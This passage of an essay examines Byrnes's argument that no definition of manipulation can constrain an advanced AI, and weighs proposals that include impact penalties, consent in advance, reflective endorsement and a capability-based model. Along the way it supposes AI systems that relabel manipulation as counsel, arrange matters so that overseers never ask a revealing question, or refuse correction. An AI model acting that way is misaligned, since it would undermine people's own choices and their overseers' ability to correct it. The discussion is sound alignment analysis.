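On Byrnes's account, people intuitively think of a want as beginning in the person who has it, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's free will and say that he manipulated the other person. But this way of thinking depends on not being able to explain people too well. Someone who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them want lunch may feel slightly less responsible for wanting it. An adviser that could explain all of Iris's wants would not see any of them as beginning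 with her. Byrnes expects such an AI to see people much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance. It might consider how its actions would affect them, but it would never consider whether it was letting them make up their own minds.

Byrnes adds that people often call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Those who are good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people could describe its own influence the same way, and then its wish to avoid manipulation would not restrain it. Byrnes currently guesses that no definition of manipulation is precise enough to help control such a system.

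### Is the distinction empty?

Experiments on free will give his account of the intuition some support. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, described to participants future brain scanners that could predict every decision perfectly. Most participants still thought that people in a world with such scanners had free will, unless the technology could also manipulate them. This suggests that people can tell prediction from manipulation even when the prediction is perfect.

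Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, checked whether participants had accepted the story. In their first experiment (102 usable responses), some people read that neuroscientists had predicted Jill's vote from her brain activity, and others read that the neuroscientists had manipulated her into it. In the first group, 94% said that she chose freely, while everyone in the second group said that she did not. But 60% of those who thought the predicted vote was free also said, in answer to three questions, that Jill could still have voted differently, which contradicted the story. Many people apparently judged her free because they ignored the perfect prediction, as Byrnes might expect.

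Even if the intuition rests on a mistake about free will, there could still be a real difference between counsel and manipulation. Philosophers have a similar dispute about responsibility. De Marco (2023), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, describes an argument that someone whom a brain surgeon has manipulated into an act seems not to be responsible for it, and that in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix everything that happens, there is no relevant difference between that person and anyone else, so nobody is responsible.

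Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a relevant difference. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* gives two explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. One is that they lack ultimate control over what they do. If that is right, Byrnes has a strong case, because nobody has such control in a deterministic universe. The other is that manipulation damages a person's psychological capacities. That difference would remain however well the manipulator understood the victim, just as poisoning differs from pneumonia even if a doctor can fully explain both deaths. But it doesn't apply to Iris, who can reason as well as ever.

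A more promising difference is what the result depends on. Phillips and Shaw found in *Manipulating morality* that people blame a wrongdoer less if a third party intended the act, but only when the act precisely matched the intention. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes a related test, which is whether different people reach different conclusions, as they do with good counsel. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments so that every listener chooses them.

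We can apply the same idea to Iris by imagining advisers with different aims. If the adviser wants more doctors, it starts with the ward and she becomes a doctor, but if it wants more music, it starts with the concert and she becomes a composer. Her career depends on the adviser's aim, so this looks like manipulation. The test does not refer to free will, and it is easier to apply with a perfect model of Iris.

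Someone still has to judge which conclusions ought to depend on the listener. A good geography teacher brings every pupil to the same view about the shape of the Earth, and nobody calls that manipulation. The commenter also points out that the dependence can be partial, as when an AI lets people choose between pink ponies and magenta mermaids but steers them away from everything else.

So Byrnes's argument gives good reason to doubt that the distinction has a simple definition, but it does not make the distinction meaningless. He could accept much of this, since he allows in replies to commenters that a confused idea can overlap with a well-defined one, and says he wants people to stop assuming that a usable definition must exist. His other worry also remains, because an AI might recognise manipulation perfectly well and have no motive to avoid it.

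### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Several researchers have looked for a rule that an AI could follow without a full definition. A 2024 proposal by Max Harms, which Byrnes discusses, would penalize an AI for any difference between a person's values after it acts and what those values would have been if it had done nothing. Harms offers this only as a stopgap, because it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

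Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that his test concerns final goals, not sub-goals. The AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there but not his values. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection, though he still didn't know how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal.

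Harms's reply relies on the distinction between means and ends, which is hard to apply because the same true story can change either. If someone who buys bacon already wants to avoid causing any suffering but does not know how pigs live, a true story about them corrects his means, and he may stop buying bacon. If he cares about each kind of animal separately, the same story may change one of his ends.

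The comparison also has odd results for Iris. She would have stayed at 0 without the adviser, so an adviser that had to give her all three reports should start with the concert report, because −1 is closer to 0 than +3 or +5. She would then become a composer, even though the rule was meant to protect her goals. If a hospital open day would otherwise have taken her to +4, the adviser should start with a medical report instead. Doing nothing is neutral only if the influences that would have reached her anyway deserve protection.

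### Informing without aiming

A different rule would let the AI provide relevant information as long as it did not aim at any particular change in what the person wants. This fits the idea that when someone is manipulated, the result follows the influencer's aim. Byrnes sees much merit in the rule, but he wants AI to explain surprising truths, especially about the dangers of AI. To explain something difficult, a teacher has to notice where the listener is confused and keep trying until they understand. An AI that had no goal for what people ended up believing would be bad at this, and what people believe affects what they want.

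One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach a particular conclusion. If they understood a warning and still dismissed it, the AI would not try to overcome their resistance. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can care whether a student follows an argument without caring whether the student agrees.

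Iris understands all three reports in any order, so her understanding gives the adviser no reason to choose one order over another. If the adviser shuffled them, she would become a doctor two times out of three. Her career would then depend on chance rather than on the adviser's aim, and Iris might not prefer that. Under a fixed rule, such as starting with the more common career, whoever wrote the rule would make the decision.

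### Limiting the size or kind of influence

An AI could also be penalised for having large effects. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that greatly change how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an extended version of this penalty in a design for AI that lets people switch it off. The design ranks deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and low impact above the AI's ordinary task. Nayebi proves that the design works in a formal model of the switch-off problem.

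However, low impact is a poor test of manipulation. As Byrnes points out, a true fact can have a large effect on what someone tries to do. Telling a man that he has a treatable tumour may change his whole year. Manipulation can also proceed in small steps. An adviser that moved Iris 0.1 points a day would move her 4 points in 40 days. A penalty on the total change would catch this, but it would also penalise the slow effects of a good education. Requiring the adviser to be truthful would not protect her either, because the reports are true in any order.

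Another commenter would limit the *kind* of influence the AI has. It could affect people's beliefs only in permitted ways. These would often be "myopic", meaning that the AI would answer the question without considering what the answer will lead people to do. If it were helping a company write rules for future AI systems, it could explain the relevant considerations but not frame the discussion to get the rules it preferred. If it thought a rule was a mistake, it could openly explain why in a note.

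The commenter accepts that such limits would make an AI less useful in some ways, and that an AI with strong goals of its own might erode them. The open note is still better than hidden framing, because people can see what the AI is trying to achieve and argue with it. But if Iris asks what the two careers are like, even a myopic adviser has to describe one first, and the order could decide her career even though the adviser isn't using it to pursue a goal.

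### What a person would conclude in the end

Perhaps the adviser should ask what Iris would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked in good conditions. Moving her towards that conclusion would count as counsel, and moving her away from it would count as manipulation. Byrnes considers this worth exploring but has doubts. Unlimited reflection might have no definite result, or might drive a person mad, and many people might not reach true beliefs. An AI confident about someone's eventual conclusions might also refuse to let that person correct it now. And he has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim.

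Iris illustrates the first doubt, because her conclusion depends on which career she hears about first, however long she reflects. A commenter describes a proposal for handling disagreement like this among a person's possible future selves, and attributes it to the research group ARC Theory. The AI would act only if those selves, taken together, approved of the action. They could question an honest AI and learn, for example, that a very persuasive advertisement would make the person fill the world with paperclips. Nearly all the selves who had not seen the advertisement would be horrified, so the AI would not show it.

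This works well when almost every future self agrees. With Iris, the adviser has to decide how to count them. If it counts each order of the three reports equally, her average is

(−1 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ +2.3

which favours medicine. If it also considers a second, equally inspiring report about music, the two careers become symmetrical and the average falls to 0. The answer depends on which true reports the adviser includes, and Iris's own values do not tell it which to include. The commenter acknowledges that weighting the possibilities is one of the proposal's difficulties, and suspects that it would produce bad results if a very superintelligent AI relied only on the views of future humans.

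### Asking beforehand

People could instead say in advance which influences they accept. They have to decide beforehand because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed. One commenter thinks honesty is enough when an AI improves someone's predictions, but that the AI needs explicit consent before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably agree to an offer to make salads more enjoyable than burgers, but would want the AI to ask.

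An ordinary adviser would find this rule hard to follow because it cannot tell which facts will change someone's ends. The superintelligent adviser can predict this, so it has an extra duty. Before giving Iris any reports, it could tell her that their order is likely to decide what she wants. She might ask to spend a week in a hospital and a week with an orchestra first, or decide not to hear the reports at all. Neither choice would reveal a correct goal, but she would have made a decision of her own before being influenced.

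Unfortunately, the warning is also a true statement, and the adviser would know which wording would lead Iris to ask for the hospital first. Commenters argued about a similar problem. One thought that people could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report any borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies would then have to admit that it was presenting them attractively, and the person could tell it to stop. Another replied that a clever enough AI could arrange matters so that nobody asked the question that would force the admission. The first commenter thought this unlikely if the AI wanted to follow instructions more than it wanted ponies. They disagreed mostly about whether developers can give an AI that motive.

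Byrnes himself objects that an AI that relies on human judgment can gradually change that judgment and the culture behind it. Fixing people's standards at one date would prevent this, but it has the same drawback as counting only a person's initial wants.

Another commenter offers a way to let standards change, based on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A change of opinion is "legitimate" if the person would trust in advance the opinions it leads to. Most people expect that taking heroin would make them want more of it, but they don't regard this as evidence that heroin is good. They might well trust the views they would form after a year of working in a hospital. The commenter suggests training a fast AI to predict the results of a slower process that people trust, so that it could learn from changes in their opinions without having a reason to cause those changes. What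 makes a process legitimate is an open question, and the commenter expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

Consent given in advance can also turn out to be a mistake. Another participant in the discussion observes that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. An adviser could reduce this risk by making it easy to stop.

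### Protecting what a person can do and choose

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) addresses the problem by building on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people are doing partly by what they are really able to do and be. A library, for example, does little for someone who cannot read or cannot get there.

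In their model, Q is the set of lives open to a person, given the person's resources, abilities and society. The person's considered values, *v*, rate each life separately on every goal that matters to them, such as family and career, without combining the ratings into one number. M is the set of lives in Q that no other available life beats by those values. An AI system may act only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person at least one life above a minimum level of basic capabilities, which include health, practical reasoning and relationships. And for every life *b* in M, some life *b′* that is still open afterwards must satisfy

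v(b′) ≥ v(b)

on every goal. The AI may close off some options, but it must not leave the person without an equally good way to pursue any of their best lives.

London and Heidari allow paternalism in rare cases. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off the train. This is justified because the man doesn't know a relevant fact, his friend knows what he would choose if he did, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off the train harms him less than riding it would. A superintelligent adviser would easily know what someone would choose if they knew the facts. But like the route finder, it could usually just tell them the missing fact, so its better predictions do little more to justify paternalism, even about means.

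The model also covers some ways the adviser could misuse the truth. Hiding an available option, or filtering information to get someone to choose what the adviser prefers, counts as deception even if every statement is true. An example would be leaving out the concert so that Iris becomes a doctor. London and Heidari also describe domination, in which one party has enough power over another's information or circumstances to get them to choose whatever it wants, regardless of their own values. An adviser that used the order of the reports to fill a shortage of doctors would come close to domination.

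But the two conditions do not rule out any of the orders. Iris hears all three reports and both careers remain open to her, so, since she wanted them equally at the start, she still has every life she then considered best. London and Heidari treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in a person's values to later work, so the conditions protect her ability to pursue her values but not how she comes to have them. Jacob Cannell, who has argued for AI that increases people's power to achieve their goals, admits a similar gap in reply to Byrnes. Such an AI might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential, and he thinks any approach to AI safety will face this trade-off.

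The capability approach might help with changing values, because London and Heidari hold that everyone has an interest in being able to revise a life plan, as well as form and pursue one. An adviser that respected this interest would keep Iris in touch with other advisers and with people in both careers, and would not let her become so dependent on it that she could not question its advice. It could do this without deciding which career she ought to want, and she could still ignore the other advisers.

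This protection is weaker once her goal has settled. At −1, Iris could still apply to medical school, but in the model no further report would make her prefer it. Other advisers would protect her much better if she met them before the first report, while they could still change her mind.
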